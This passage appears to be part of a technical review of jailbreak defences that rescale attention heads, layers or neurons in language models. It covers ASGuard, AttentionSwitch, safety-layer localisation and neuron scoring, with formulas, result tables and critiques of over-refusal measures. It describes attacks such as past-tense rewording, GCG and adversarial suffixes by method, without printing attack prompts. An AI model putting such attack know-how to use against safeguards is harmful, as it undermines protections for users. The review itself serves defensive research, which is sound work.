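Chu and colleagues set their scaling factors by hand, and the best setting differed from one model to the next. Two other groups use gradient descent to learn a small set of numbers that control how strongly each attention head is scaled. With only 30 example prompts, one of these methods, AttentionSwitch, raised the share of attacks rejected from 71% to 97%, averaged over five models, and slightly increased over-refusal. However, neither group reports whether its learned factors are mostly above or below 1, so the results are better evidence for scaling heads in general than for amplifying them.

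### Finding the heads behind one jailbreak

*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) aims to repair a single weakness. Models that refuse a harmful request often answer it when the attacker rewords it in the past tense, as if asking about history. The paper looks for the heads that this trick depends on. Removing these heads should make the model safer, so they are not safety heads.

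They began with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, had a language model write 20 past-tense versions of each, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the target model's answers. This gave them one group of requests that the target model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and another that it refused in both.

For each group they traced a circuit with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. The method treats the model as a network with an edge wherever the output of one component $u$ feeds a later component $v$, and scores every edge:

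$$\text{score}(u\to v) = \Delta z_u \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial(\text{input of } v)}$$

The term $\Delta z_u$ is the difference in $u$'s output between the past-tense run and the present-tense run. The other factor is the gradient of a loss $L$, averaged over $m = 100$ points between the two runs. An edge scores highly if $u$'s output changes a lot between the runs and the loss is sensitive to that change when it reaches $v$. This approximates activation patching without a separate run for every edge.

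Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, compared the two circuits, and picked out the heads that appeared only in the circuit for successful jailbreaks. There were 11 in Llama-3.1-8B, 7 in Qwen2.5-7B, 9 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 in OLMo-2-7B, or roughly 1% of each model's heads. Zeroing them lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 13 points, while zeroing random heads lowered it by 1 or 2. The heads therefore contribute to the jailbreak, but most of the attack's success does not depend on them.

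The circuits may differ partly because of the model's answers rather than tense. The past-tense run included the model's harmful answer in the successful group but a refusal in the other group. Some of the 11 Llama heads may respond to the text of a harmful answer rather than to the past tense. A simple classifier that reads a single head's output could tell past from present tense with 77% accuracy for the best head and 73% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

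Park and colleagues also ran Sahara, Zhou and colleagues' search, on Llama-3.1. The search often found heads that appear in both circuits, but less often found those specific to the tense attack. Fixing one jailbreak may therefore require working on different heads than strengthening refusals in general.

### A fixed vector for each head

Instead of one factor per head, ASGuard learns one factor for each channel, meaning each number in the head's output before the output projection:

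$$H' = H \odot s$$

Here $H$ is the head's output, $s$ is the learned vector, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. If a head's output is $(3, 4)$, a single factor of 2 gives $(6, 8)$, which points in the same direction, while $s = (2, 0.5)$ gives $(6, 2)$, which does not. Channel-wise scaling can therefore change the direction of a head's output as well as its size. Each Llama-3.1-8B head has 128 channels, so the 11 heads need 1,408 learned numbers. Because the vector is the same for every prompt, a defender can build it into the output projection, as with any fixed factor.

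Training adjusts only these vectors, to make refusals more likely on the jailbreak prompts. The loss includes no harmless prompts, so it does not penalize the model for refusing them.

Park and colleagues therefore added another stage, preventative fine-tuning. They attach the trained vectors, freeze them, fine-tune the model's own weights on refusals, and then remove the vectors. This is meant to teach the model to refuse without using the route that the jailbreak exploits, so that it still refuses once the route reopens. The finished model contains no scaling, so this version of ASGuard uses scaling only in training and is not inference-time amplification.

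The table gives each measure for the unmodified model, the model with the scaling vectors attached, and the model after the full procedure. The over-refusal figures come from OR-Bench's hard prompts.

| Model | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 → 13 → 8% | 28.9 → 66.2 → 66.8% | 68.2 → 64.3 → 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 → 37 → 8% | 12.9 → 42.6 → 70.5% | 74.2 → 73.1 → 74.0 |
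| Gemma-2-9B | 38 → 26 → 19% | 70.5 → 72.4 → 88.0% | 72.2 → 50.3 → 72.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 → 17 → 9% | 43.5 → 48.8 → 69.2% | 60.5 → 59.5 → 60.6 |

Scaling alone made attacks succeed less often in every model, but it lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 22 points. Fine-tuning restored the MMLU scores and reduced attack success further, but three of the four models now refuse at least two-thirds of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, up from less than half, and Gemma refuses 88%. On prompts from the same collection, Chu and colleagues' fixed edit raised over-refusal by at most 17 points, while ASGuard raised it by 17.5 to 57.6 points.

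Park and colleagues nonetheless describe the method as minimising over-refusal relative to other defences. Their claim rests partly on a combined score that averages the fall in attack success with a measure of robustness. Over-refusal makes up only a third of the robustness measure, so it has little weight in the combined score. On Qwen2.5, a model given ordinary fine-tuning refused 98.5% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, yet its combined score was 58.7, against 58.8 for ASGuard.

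The past-tense results may also be optimistic. Training and testing both used past-tense versions of JailbreakBench requests, and Park and colleagues mention no requests held back for the test. Results on other attacks are better evidence. Training the Llama model against the past-tense attack also reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 15% to 1%, and that of LogiBreak, which rewrites requests as formal logic, from 30% to 15%. But the trained model refuses two-thirds of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it has become more reluctant generally, and this could account for much of the transfer.

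When they repeated the search on those two attacks, they found four heads for GCG and two for LogiBreak. Only one of the six, head 3 of layer 0, was also on the past-tense list. If every jailbreak depends on a different small set of heads, a defender would need a new search for each.

### What random heads can do

Park and colleagues ran a control that most fixed-factor studies lack. They trained scaling vectors in the same way for ten Llama-3.1 heads that appeared in neither circuit. Attack success fell from 42% to 25%, compared with 13% for the chosen heads, so scaling heads with no apparent link to the jailbreak produced more than half the reduction. It also did less harm, with over-refusal at 43.3% instead of 66.2% and an MMLU score three points higher.

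After preventative fine-tuning, the ranking on over-refusal reversed. The random heads produced a model with 5% attack success but 89.0% over-refusal, compared with 8% and 66.8% for the chosen heads.

Some of this flexibility probably comes from scaling each channel separately. A vector of 128 factors can turn almost any head's output towards refusal, so a successful learned vector is weak evidence that the head originally mattered for safety.

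### One factor per head and token

AttentionSwitch, the method of Obidov and colleagues, removes that freedom. It multiplies the whole output of a head by a single positive number, so the output keeps its direction. The number can change from token to token, though, because the method computes it from the head's query vector. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$ at token $t$,

$$\alpha_{\ell h t} = \exp\left[\lambda\, g\left(\frac{\tilde q_{\ell h t}^{\top} w_{\ell h}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + b_{\ell h}\right)\right]$$

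It works like this:

1. Take the query vector and rescale it to a standard size, which gives $\tilde q$.
2. Take its dot product with a learned vector $w$, divide by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$, and add a learned number $b$. The result is a score for this token.
3. Pass the score through $g$, the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.
4. Multiply by $\lambda$, which Obidov and colleagues set to $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, and take the exponential.

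The factor $\alpha = e^{\lambda g}$ is always positive, and the choice of $\lambda$ keeps it between 1/5 and 5. The head's output roughly doubles when $\lambda g$ is 0.69 and halves when it is −0.69.

| Score from step 2 | $\lambda g$ | Factor $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.55 | 0.21 |
| −0.46 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.46 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 4.7 |

Each selected head needs $d_h + 1$ learned parameters, which is 129 in Llama-3.1-8B. Scaling a fifth of that model's heads takes about 26,000 parameters, compared with eight billion in the whole model.

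Computing the factor from the query could help when an adversarial suffix has weakened a head's output so much that doubling it is not enough. The factor could rise to 3 or 4 on such a prompt and stay near 1 on a harmless one. Whether the trained factors behave this way is unknown.

The scaling applies only while the model reads the prompt. As it reads, every layer stores a key vector and a value vector for each token, which later tokens use when they attend back to the prompt. Scaling a head changes the residual stream, which changes the stored vectors in all the layers above, and these keep influencing the answer after the scaling stops. Scaling at the last prompt token also directly affects the first word of the answer. Chu and colleagues' edit, by contrast, amplifies refusal heads throughout the answer.

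### Choosing the heads during training

Obidov and colleagues argue that the best heads to scale depend on how strongly one scales them, and the reverse, so they train both together. Every head $j$ gets a trainable selection score $s_j$. At each training step the method adds random noise $\gamma_j$ from a Gumbel distribution, and scales the $K$ heads with the highest totals:

$$z_j = s_j + \gamma_j$$

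The noise lets the method try lower-ranked heads. In an invented example with four heads and $K = 2$, the scores are 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5. Without noise, the method would always scale heads 1 and 2. If the noise at one step is 0.1, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.3, the totals become 1.1, 0.4, 1.4 and −0.2, and the method scales heads 1 and 3 instead. If scaling head 3 helps, training raises its score.

Like Yu and colleagues' mask training, the method computes gradients from a smooth substitute for the hard choice. The substitute is $K$ times the softmax of the totals. At a softmax temperature of 1, it gives the four heads weights of about 0.64, 0.32, 0.87 and 0.17, which add up to 2.

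Training has three stages, and the model's own weights stay frozen throughout:

1. For 8 passes over the data, train the scaling parameters with every head active.
2. For 12 passes, train the selection scores and the scaling parameters together.
3. Drop the noise, fix the $K$ heads with the highest scores, and train only their scaling parameters for 8 more passes.

Half of the training prompts are harmful and half are harmless. The target for a harmful prompt is a refusal in the model's usual wording, and the target for a harmless prompt is the unmodified model's answer. A factor that makes the model refuse harmless requests therefore increases the loss, which was not the case in the training of ASGuard's vectors.

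### Results on five models

Obidov and colleagues tested five models on 2,115 harmful prompts not used in training, split evenly over nine attack types. One type is a plain harmful request. The other eight are human-written jailbreaks, PAIR, and six methods, including GCG, that use the model's gradients to search for an adversarial string.

The table shows each model before and after training on 30 prompts, with 20% of the heads scaled. The over-refusal figures come from 250 XSTest prompts.

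| Model | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 → 99.6% | 7.6 → 13.2% | 53.1 → 53.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.7 → 92.1% | 18.0 → 17.6% | 49.2 → 49.5 |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 43.2 → 91.6% | 4.0 → 4.4% | 63.5 → 64.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 77.8 → 99.8% | 10.8 → 10.8% | 50.4 → 48.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.8 → 99.9% | 2.8 → 4.4% | 72.2 → 72.7 |

The average rejection rate rose from 71.2% to 96.58%. OpenChat, initially the weakest model, gained 48 points, and Llama, which already resisted most of the attacks, gained 12. Average over-refusal rose from 8.6% to 10.1%, with most of the increase in Llama. Average MMLU scores did not change. With 120 training prompts, rejection reached 99.05%, but over-refusal rose to 13.0%.

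The models also answered 97.7% of ordinary instructions, down from 99.1%. This check is useful because, unlike MMLU, it requires the models to write text, but the limit is 128 tokens, so it doesn't measure damage in longer answers.

AttentionSwitch reports much better over-refusal figures than ASGuard, but it uses XSTest, while ASGuard uses OR-Bench. Unmodified Llama-3.1-8B refuses 7.6% of XSTest prompts and 28.9% of OR-Bench prompts, so a defence can more easily look harmless on XSTest.

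Five of the six attack types left out of the training data use gradients to search for adversarial strings, as GCG does, and GCG was in the training data, so they are a weaker test of generalisation than they seem. However, Obidov and colleagues also trained on 15 plain harmful requests with no jailbreaks, alongside 15 harmless ones, and the models still rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. The rate was higher, at 98.32%, after training on 15 human-written jailbreaks.

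In the main experiment, the defence was weakest against human-written jailbreaks. After training on the mixture of 30 prompts, which contains just five such jailbreaks, DeepSeek rejected only 73% of human-written jailbreaks and OpenChat 74%. With 120 prompts, these figures rose to 99% and 94%. Rejection rates are also lower for every model when attackers optimise against the defended model.

The method adds little computing time. Training took about a minute on average for 30 prompts on a server with two A100 GPUs, and the scaling added about 5 milliseconds to an average generation time of 197 milliseconds.

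### Comparison with other defences

The table gives each defence's averages over the five models after training on 30 prompts. DDPO, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, adds a trained vector to the input of one layer as if it were an extra token. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights.

| Defence | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Over-refusal | MMLU |
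|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% | 57.7 |
| AttentionSwitch | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% | 57.7 |
| DDPO | 96.0% | 91.2% | 12.2% | 55.4 |
| ASGuard | 79.5% | 97.8% | 11.7% | 57.5 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 95.6% | 67.6% | 32.7% | 41.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.1% | 24.6% | 81.6% | 32.4 |

DDPO, the closest competitor, rejects almost as many attacks as AttentionSwitch. AttentionSwitch's main advantage is that it answers more of the ordinary requests.

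After full fine-tuning, four of the five models scored about 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing. A developer would notice this and train more gently or on more data, so the comparison shows how hard it is to fine-tune on 30 prompts but is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

ASGuard's low score warrants even more caution. Park and colleagues built it to repair one known attack, the past-tense attack, which is not among the nine attack types tested here.

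The training settings also differ. Obidov and colleagues trained ASGuard's scaling vectors for 3 passes with a learning rate of 0.001, and describe these settings as consistent with the original implementation. Park and colleagues list up to 9 passes and learning rates of 0.05 to 0.1, which are at least 50 times higher. Their learning rate for the fine-tuning stage is also 7 to 15 times higher.

Common optimisers move each number by about the learning rate at every step. If every factor starts at 1 and training takes one step per prompt, 3 passes over 30 prompts are 90 steps, which could move a factor to about 1.09 or 0.91 at most. This may be why ASGuard barely changed DeepSeek (61.7% to 62.1%) or Vicuna (77.8% to 78.4%). But it raised OpenChat from 43% to 75%, perhaps through the fine-tuning stage.

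Neither study compared its learned factors with scaling a fixed list of safety heads by two. The studies also used different models, attacks and judges, so their published results can't be used to estimate how much learned factors improve on hand-set ones.

### Dynamic factors matter more than joint selection

Obidov and colleagues tested which parts of AttentionSwitch account for its results. They compared choosing heads and factors jointly with choosing the heads beforehand, and factors that depend on the query with constant ones. Each figure is an average over the five models after training on 30 prompts.

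| Choice of heads | Factors | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together with the factors | Dynamic | 96.58% | 10.08% |
| Beforehand | Dynamic | 92.65% | 14.40% |
| Together with the factors | Constant | 82.87% | 11.36% |
| Beforehand | Constant | 80.78% | 10.96% |

Making the factors dynamic, so that they depend on the query, adds 12 to 14 points. Learning the choice of heads jointly with the factors, which the paper's title emphasises, adds 2 to 4.

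The advantage of dynamic factors over constant ones comes mostly from the weaker models. Constant factors were enough for Llama and Gemma, which rejected 98% and 96% of attacks with them. In OpenChat, constant factors raised rejection only from 43% to 56%, while dynamic factors raised it to 92%. This may be because training penalises any factor that changes the answers to harmless prompts. A constant factor has to suit both harmful and harmless prompts, so it probably stays close to 1, while a dynamic factor can be large just for the prompts that need it.

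The benefit of joint selection also depends on what it is compared with. When Obidov and colleagues picked the heads with ASGuard's selection procedure and then trained dynamic factors for them, the models rejected 94.73% of attacks, less than 2 points below joint selection. A poor selection has little advantage over scaling every head in the model, which gave 92.26%, compared with 92.65% for heads chosen beforehand.

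They also tried a separate factor for each channel, in the style of ASGuard but dynamic. This rejected about as many attacks as the single factor (96.21%) but raised over-refusal from 10.08% to 12.72% and lowered the share of ordinary requests answered from 97.68% to 95.88%. The differences are small, but the single factor had lower over-refusal in all five models. The extra parameters seem to hurt when there are so few training prompts.

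### How many heads are enough?

Obidov and colleagues varied the share of heads that the method scales. The table gives the average rejection rate for 30, 60 and 120 training prompts.

| Heads scaled | 30 prompts | 60 prompts | 120 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77.6% | 81.8% | 85.8% |
| 10% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| 20% | 96.6% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| 30% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 95.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
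| 100% | 92.3% | 95.8% | 96.7% |

Rejection is highest when the method scales 20% to 30% of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B that is 200 to 300 heads, several times more than the 62 or so that Chu and colleagues doubled. With 30 prompts, scaling 1% of heads (10 heads) cut the share of successful attacks only from 29% to 22%, while scaling 20% cut it to 3%.

This result seems to conflict with the ablation studies, in which a few tens of heads accounted for much of a model's refusals. If ten heads controlled refusal, a method that can choose any ten and scale them by a factor of up to 5 should do better. The result is evidence against the strongest claims that refusal is concentrated in a few heads, at least for these models and attacks.

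This result doesn't show that refusal depends on a fifth of all heads. The method has to select exactly $K$ heads, and some of the 200 may have factors close to 1 and do almost nothing. It is also hard to find the right ten heads out of a thousand from 15 harmful prompts. With 120 prompts, the 1% version halved the share of successful attacks, so poor selection probably explains part of its weakness at 30 prompts. The cap of 5 on each factor also limits how much ten heads can contribute.

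The heads seem to be partly interchangeable. Obidov and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and any two runs shared 71% to 79% of their selected heads, depending on the model. Random selections would share 20%. In Llama, over 40 of the roughly 205 selected heads changed between runs, yet the rejection rate stayed at about 99.5%. A stable core of heads may produce most of the effect while the others matter little, or several different groups of heads may be able to produce the same effect.

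Scaling every head gives worse results than scaling a fifth of them, even though a method that can scale every head could leave most of the factors at 1. With so little data, the method probably fits accidental features of the training prompts instead. The gap between scaling 20% and 100% of heads narrows from 4.3 points with 30 prompts to 2.3 with 120, which is consistent with this explanation.

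### Do the learned factors amplify or attenuate?

AttentionSwitch can turn heads up or down, scaling their output to between a fifth and five times the original. Obidov and colleagues report results by attack, random seed and number of heads, but not the trained factors, so it is unclear whether the method mainly turns up heads that promote refusal or turns down heads that work against it.

Learned factors could plausibly either amplify or attenuate a head. Amplifying the continuation heads that Deng and colleagues studied made attacks more successful, so attenuating such heads might make a model safer. The factors may also vary by prompt, for example amplifying a head on a harmful request and attenuating it on a harmless one.

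ASGuard probably scales its heads down, because zeroing them weakens the jailbreak. Park and colleagues describe the learned vectors as suppressing the heads' output, but they don't publish the values, and a vector can lower some channels of a head while raising others.

Restricting $\lambda g$ to positive values in AttentionSwitch would allow only amplification, and restricting it to negative values would allow only attenuation. Training both versions and comparing them with the full method would show how much of the gain comes from each.

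## Can whole layers or neurons be amplified instead of heads?

The defences described so far multiply the output of attention heads. Researchers can also scale larger units, such as bands of neighbouring layers, or smaller ones, the neurons inside the MLP blocks. Scaling neurons along with heads made five of six tested models much harder to jailbreak but made the sixth easier. Almost no one has tested amplifying whole layers as a defence.

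### Locating a band of safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where a chat model starts to treat harmful requests differently from harmless ones. They studied the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini. They put every request into the same template, so the last token of the prompt was always the same colon. The vector at that position starts out identical for every request, so any later difference must come from information the layers bring in from elsewhere in the prompt.

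They ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests through each model and recorded this vector after every layer. They then drew random pairs 500 times and compared two angles:

$$\text{gap}_k = \text{avg}\big(\angle(v^k_{n}, v^k_{m}) - \angle(v^k_{n}, v^k_{n'})\big)$$

Here $v^k_n$ and $v^k_{n'}$ are the vectors after layer $k$ for two harmless requests, and $v^k_m$ is the vector for a harmful one. If two harmless requests are 25 degrees apart at some layer, and a harmless and a harmful request are 55 degrees apart, the gap is 30 degrees. This is the separation due to harmfulness, beyond the ordinary difference between topics. In all four models, the gap was close to zero in the first layers, widened in the middle layers and then levelled off. The layers where it widens are the first estimate of the band.

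### Scaling as a measuring tool

The curves show only roughly where the band is. To find its edges, Li and colleagues multiplied the parameters of a candidate band by a factor $\alpha$ and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model refused. They moved the upper edge until this count peaked, then did the same with the lower edge. They counted these over-refusals because the models already refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so moving an edge by one layer barely changes the number of harmful requests answered. For example, Llama-3 answered 9 harmful requests whether they scaled layers 6 to 12 or layers 7 to 12.

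The search in Llama-2, with $\alpha = 1.15$, gave these counts:

| Layers scaled | Over-refusals (of 721) |
|---|---|
| None | 169 |
| 9–12 | 187 |
| 9–13 | 227 |
| 9–14 | 237 |
| 9–15 | 218 |
| 8–14 | 263 |
| 7–14 | 268 |
| 6–14 | 297 |
| 5–14 | 189 |

The refusal count peaks with layers 6 to 14, so Li and colleagues identify those as Llama-2's safety layers. They reason that adding a layer that matters for safety raises the count, while adding an irrelevant one dilutes the effect. Dilution is a doubtful explanation for the lower edge, where including layer 5 removes 108 refusals. Later layers depend on the general processing done in early ones, so scaling layer 5 may have damaged the model, leaving it to write fewer recognisable refusals. The peak may therefore mark where damage overtakes the gain in refusals, which is not necessarily the edge of the safety layers.

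The defence in this work is to freeze the band's parameters during fine-tuning, rather than scale them, so that the new training does not erode the model's refusals. Llama-3 answered 5.8% of harmful requests before it was fine-tuned on harmless financial questions. Afterwards, it answered 44.4% if all its layers had been trained and 9.6% if the band had been frozen. Freezing other layers did not help. This is fairly good evidence that the band matters for refusal, but the experiment did not include jailbreaks.

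### What a scaled band does to a model

One result does look like a defence. When Li and colleagues scaled layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3 by 1.2, the number of harmful requests it was inclined to answer fell from 29 to 9 of the 520 in AdvBench, or from about 6% to 2%. These requests had no jailbreak attached. Scaling layers 7 to 10 by the same factor raised over-refusals from 139 to 272 of 721 harmless requests, or from 19% to 38%.

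The useful range of $\alpha$ is also narrow. Scaling layers 7 to 12 by only 1.05 raised Llama-3's over-refusals from 139 to 199. At 1.5, the model answered "How to kill time?" by repeating a sentence about making a smile. Chu and colleagues scaled 62 heads by 2 without this kind of breakdown.

The difference comes partly from what gets multiplied. Amplifying a head scales only its output projection. If a defender scales every weight matrix in a layer by $\alpha$, the query and key matrices both grow, so the raw attention scores grow by $\alpha^2$ and attention becomes more sharply focused. The value and output matrices also grow, which multiplies the attention output by $\alpha^2$ as well. Scaling by 1.2 therefore multiplies the attention output by 1.44, and scaling by 1.5 multiplies it by 2.25, in each of six consecutive layers. Scaling a band of layers also amplifies every head and neuron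 in it, including those that work against refusal.

Li and colleagues chose their factors to locate the edges, raising $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05 until the over-refusal counts for neighbouring bands differed clearly. A defender would choose a factor by its effects on jailbreaks and ordinary use, but nobody seems to have measured these effects for a scaled band of layers.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on the causes of security failures in language models, describes a different kind of layer-based defence called Layer-specific Editing (LED). LED prunes layers to find the ones that safety depends on, then adjusts parameters by gradient descent until the model's internal states resemble those of a safe answer. It found safety layers early in the model, typically in layers 2 to 6. Li and colleagues note that LED's layers for Llama-2 are entirely different from theirs. The head-scoring methods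 similarly identify different heads.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) skips layers at inference time, which is equivalent to scaling their contribution by zero. It trains a classifier on each layer's activations to tell jailbreak prompts from benign ones, and skips the layers where the classifier does best, treating them as the most susceptible. But these layers could equally be the ones that detect harm, in which case a defender would want to amplify them. The classifier's accuracy cannot show which is true, because it does not measure how later layers use the information in a layer.

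The evidence for amplifying whole layers is thin. It comes mostly from one localisation experiment, in which the model became somewhat safer on plain requests but also refused twice as many harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

### Scoring neurons

Neurons have a better record. Chu and colleagues score them with the same refusal direction that they use for refusal heads. If $a_{j,t}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at token $t$ of an answer $y$, and $w_j$ is the fixed vector that the neuron writes, its safety alignment coefficient is the average amount that it writes along the refusal direction $d$ of its layer, over answers to harmful prompts:

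$$c_j = \mathbb{E}_{y_{\text{harm}}}\Big[\Big\langle \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} a_{j,t}(y)\,w_j,\; d\Big\rangle\Big]$$

Because $w_j$ does not change, the score is the neuron's average activation multiplied by the dot product of $w_j$ with $d$. A neuron scores highly if it is active during refusals and its vector points towards refusal. If the average activation is 0.5 and the dot product is 2, the score is 1. A neuron whose vector points the same way but which never activates scores 0.

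The sign of the score matters for neurons, as it does for heads. *SoK* describes separate work that found "rejection" neurons and "conformity" neurons in the same models. The signed score leaves out conformity neurons, which would presumably make a model more compliant if amplified. It has the same two weaknesses as the score for refusal heads, since it does not account for harmless answers and may favour later layers.

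The top 1% of neurons is a much larger set than the top 3% of heads. LLaMA-3-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so 1% is about 4,600. The lists of top neurons are slightly less stable than the lists of top heads. In Chu and colleagues' resampling test, the overlap ranged from 0.72 in Guanaco to 0.91 in LLaMA-3 for neurons, and from 0.79 to 0.97 for refusal heads.

### Scaling neurons, with and without heads

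Chu and colleagues tested amplifying neurons alone at only one setting, scaling the top 1% by 1.5. In a separate test, they doubled the top 3% of both kinds of head and also scaled the top 1%, 2% or 3% of neurons by 1.5, 2 or 2.5, which gave nine settings. The table gives the share of safe answers under GCG, then under ADV-LLM. Both attacks were built against the unmodified models. The last column comes from the nine-setting test and the others from the main experiment.

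| Model | Unmodified | Neurons only (1%, × 1.5) | Heads only (× 2) | Heads and neurons (1%, × 1.5) | Heads and neurons (3%, × 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72 / 14 | 96 / 23 | 99 / 89 | 97 / 27 | 67 / 19 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 55 / 10 | 70 / 44 | 87 / 92 | 95 / 99 | 99 / 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 / 9 | 66 / 12 | 86 / 48 | 87 / 68 | 96 / 97 |
| Guanaco-7B | 6 / 10 | 22 / 44 | 30 / 41 | 45 / 71 | 83 / 85 |
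| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 / 3 | 88 / 41 | 56 / 12 | 89 / 43 | 99 / 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 / 8 | 91 / 42 | 93 / 19 | 100 / 29 | 98 / 84 |

Amplifying neurons alone made every model safer. It worked best in Qwen2.5, where a factor of 1.5 raised the safety rate under GCG from 27% to 88%, compared with 56% from doubling the heads. Amplifying the heads as well added only one or two points. The heads mattered more in LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and amplifying neurons alone left Mistral with almost no protection against ADV-LLM.

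Excluding LLaMA-3, the last column has the best results in the literature on fixed scaling factors. Averaged over the other five models, doubling 3% of neurons as well as the heads gives a safety rate of 93% under ADV-LLM and 95% under GCG, compared with 42% and 70% when only the heads are doubled. Even Guanaco becomes fairly safe. Doubling the neurons lowers MMLU by about two points on average, in addition to the two points lost by doubling the heads.

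These five models also tolerated larger factors for neurons than for heads. At a factor of 2.5, none of them fell below 77% under either attack, whereas tripling the chosen heads made several models less safe than without any edit. Chu and colleagues did not test larger factors for neurons, so the highest factor the models can tolerate is unknown. They report over-refusal only for their final edited models, not for these settings, some of which use far more amplification. As with heads, they report no comparison with the same number of random neurons.

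### Why LLaMA-3 got worse

In LLaMA-3, amplifying neurons as well as doubling the heads lowered the safety rate under ADV-LLM from 89% to 27% at the mildest setting, and the share of plain harmful requests the model handled safely fell from 100% to 91%. The safety rate under ADV-LLM did not exceed 42% in any of the nine settings. With the top 1% of neurons scaled by 2.5, the safety rate was 9% under GCG and 5% under ADV-LLM.

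The drop also appears on a second dataset and with a second judge. On MaliciousInstruct, the safety rate under ADV-LLM fell from 98% when amplifying heads alone to 49% when amplifying neurons as well, below the unmodified model's 63%. On the main collection, the rate measured by string matching fell from 92% to 24%.

General damage does not explain the result at the mildest setting, because LLaMA-3's MMLU score was 63.3% with the heads doubled and 63.1% with the neurons added. At a neuron factor of 2 the score drops to 55.5%, so damage probably does contribute there. The neuron list may no longer fit the edited model, because Chu and colleagues scored the neurons in the unmodified model. Doubling the heads changes the neurons' input, and some may then write in other directions. Alternatively, the two edits together may push the signal past the level that later layers can use. Rescoring the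 neurons after doubling the heads would be a simple way to test the first explanation.

The judges can also give conflicting results for neuron edits. In Guanaco, the full edit lowered the safety rate on plain MaliciousInstruct requests from 63% to 38% according to Llama Guard, but raised the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase from 39% to 82%. Many of those answers may have followed the refusal phrase with something harmful or garbled.

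### Attention recognises, MLPs refuse

Weng, He and colleagues (2026) propose in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* that attention brings in the information that a request is harmful, and that the MLP blocks turn this information into a push towards refusing. This would explain why neurons matter so much even though only attention heads can look back at the request. The researchers tested the proposal on 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model and the chat model trained from it.

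They measure the two jobs separately. For recognition, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only what one attention or MLP block adds to the residual stream. For refusal, they convert the stream at some point into scores for possible next tokens, and compare a set $R$ of words that open refusals with a set $C$ of words that open compliant answers:

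$$\text{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Here $z_r(h)$ is the score of token $r$ given the stream $h$. The refusal writing of a block is the RES just after the block minus the RES just before it. Suppose each set has a single token. Before an MLP, the refusal token scores 2 and the compliant token scores 3, and after it they score 4 and 3. RES goes from −1 to 1, so the MLP's refusal writing is 2. If its refusal writing on harmless prompts is 0.5, the difference of 1.5 is the part that responds to harm.

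Attention blocks had higher average probe accuracy than MLP blocks in all 36 models, with the largest lead in the early layers. In all 18 chat models, MLP blocks wrote more harm-specific refusal than attention blocks, mostly near the end of the network. Chat training increased how much refusal the MLPs wrote in every base-chat pair but did not systematically improve recognition.

This last finding, that probes can tell harmful from harmless requests in base models, conflicts with a conclusion by Li and colleagues. They saw no gap in angle between the two kinds of request in three base models and inferred that such models cannot tell them apart. Both measurements may be correct, because the angle between two long vectors mostly reflects their largest components, while a probe can pick out a small one. Safety training would then enlarge a difference that pre-training had already created, which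 also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that an aligned model stays safe with its base model's attention weights.

The late MLPs don't produce refusals by themselves, though. When Li and colleagues transplanted the second half of the Llama-3 chat model's layers into the base model, the hybrid answered questions better but still refused nothing. The base model's earlier layers did not supply what the late layers need in order to refuse.

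### The causal tests

Weng and colleagues tested the link between the two stages with activation patching on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They copied the attention output of a few chosen layers from the harmful run into the harmless run and checked whether the model now refused. Then they repeated the patch while holding a few later MLP blocks at their values from the unpatched harmless run. If stronger recognition causes refusals through those MLPs, holding them fixed should cancel the effect. They also patched in the reverse direction, from harmless into harmful.

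The table gives the results out of 100 prompts for the four models without reasoning. Each cell shows the ordinary run, the run with swapped attention, and the run with swapped attention and fixed MLPs.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 → 24 → 14 | 8 → 10 → 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 → 39 → 14 | 7 → 16 → 11 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14 → 58 → 16 | 4 → 22 → 5 |
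| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 → 29 → 31 | 2 → 2 → 3 |

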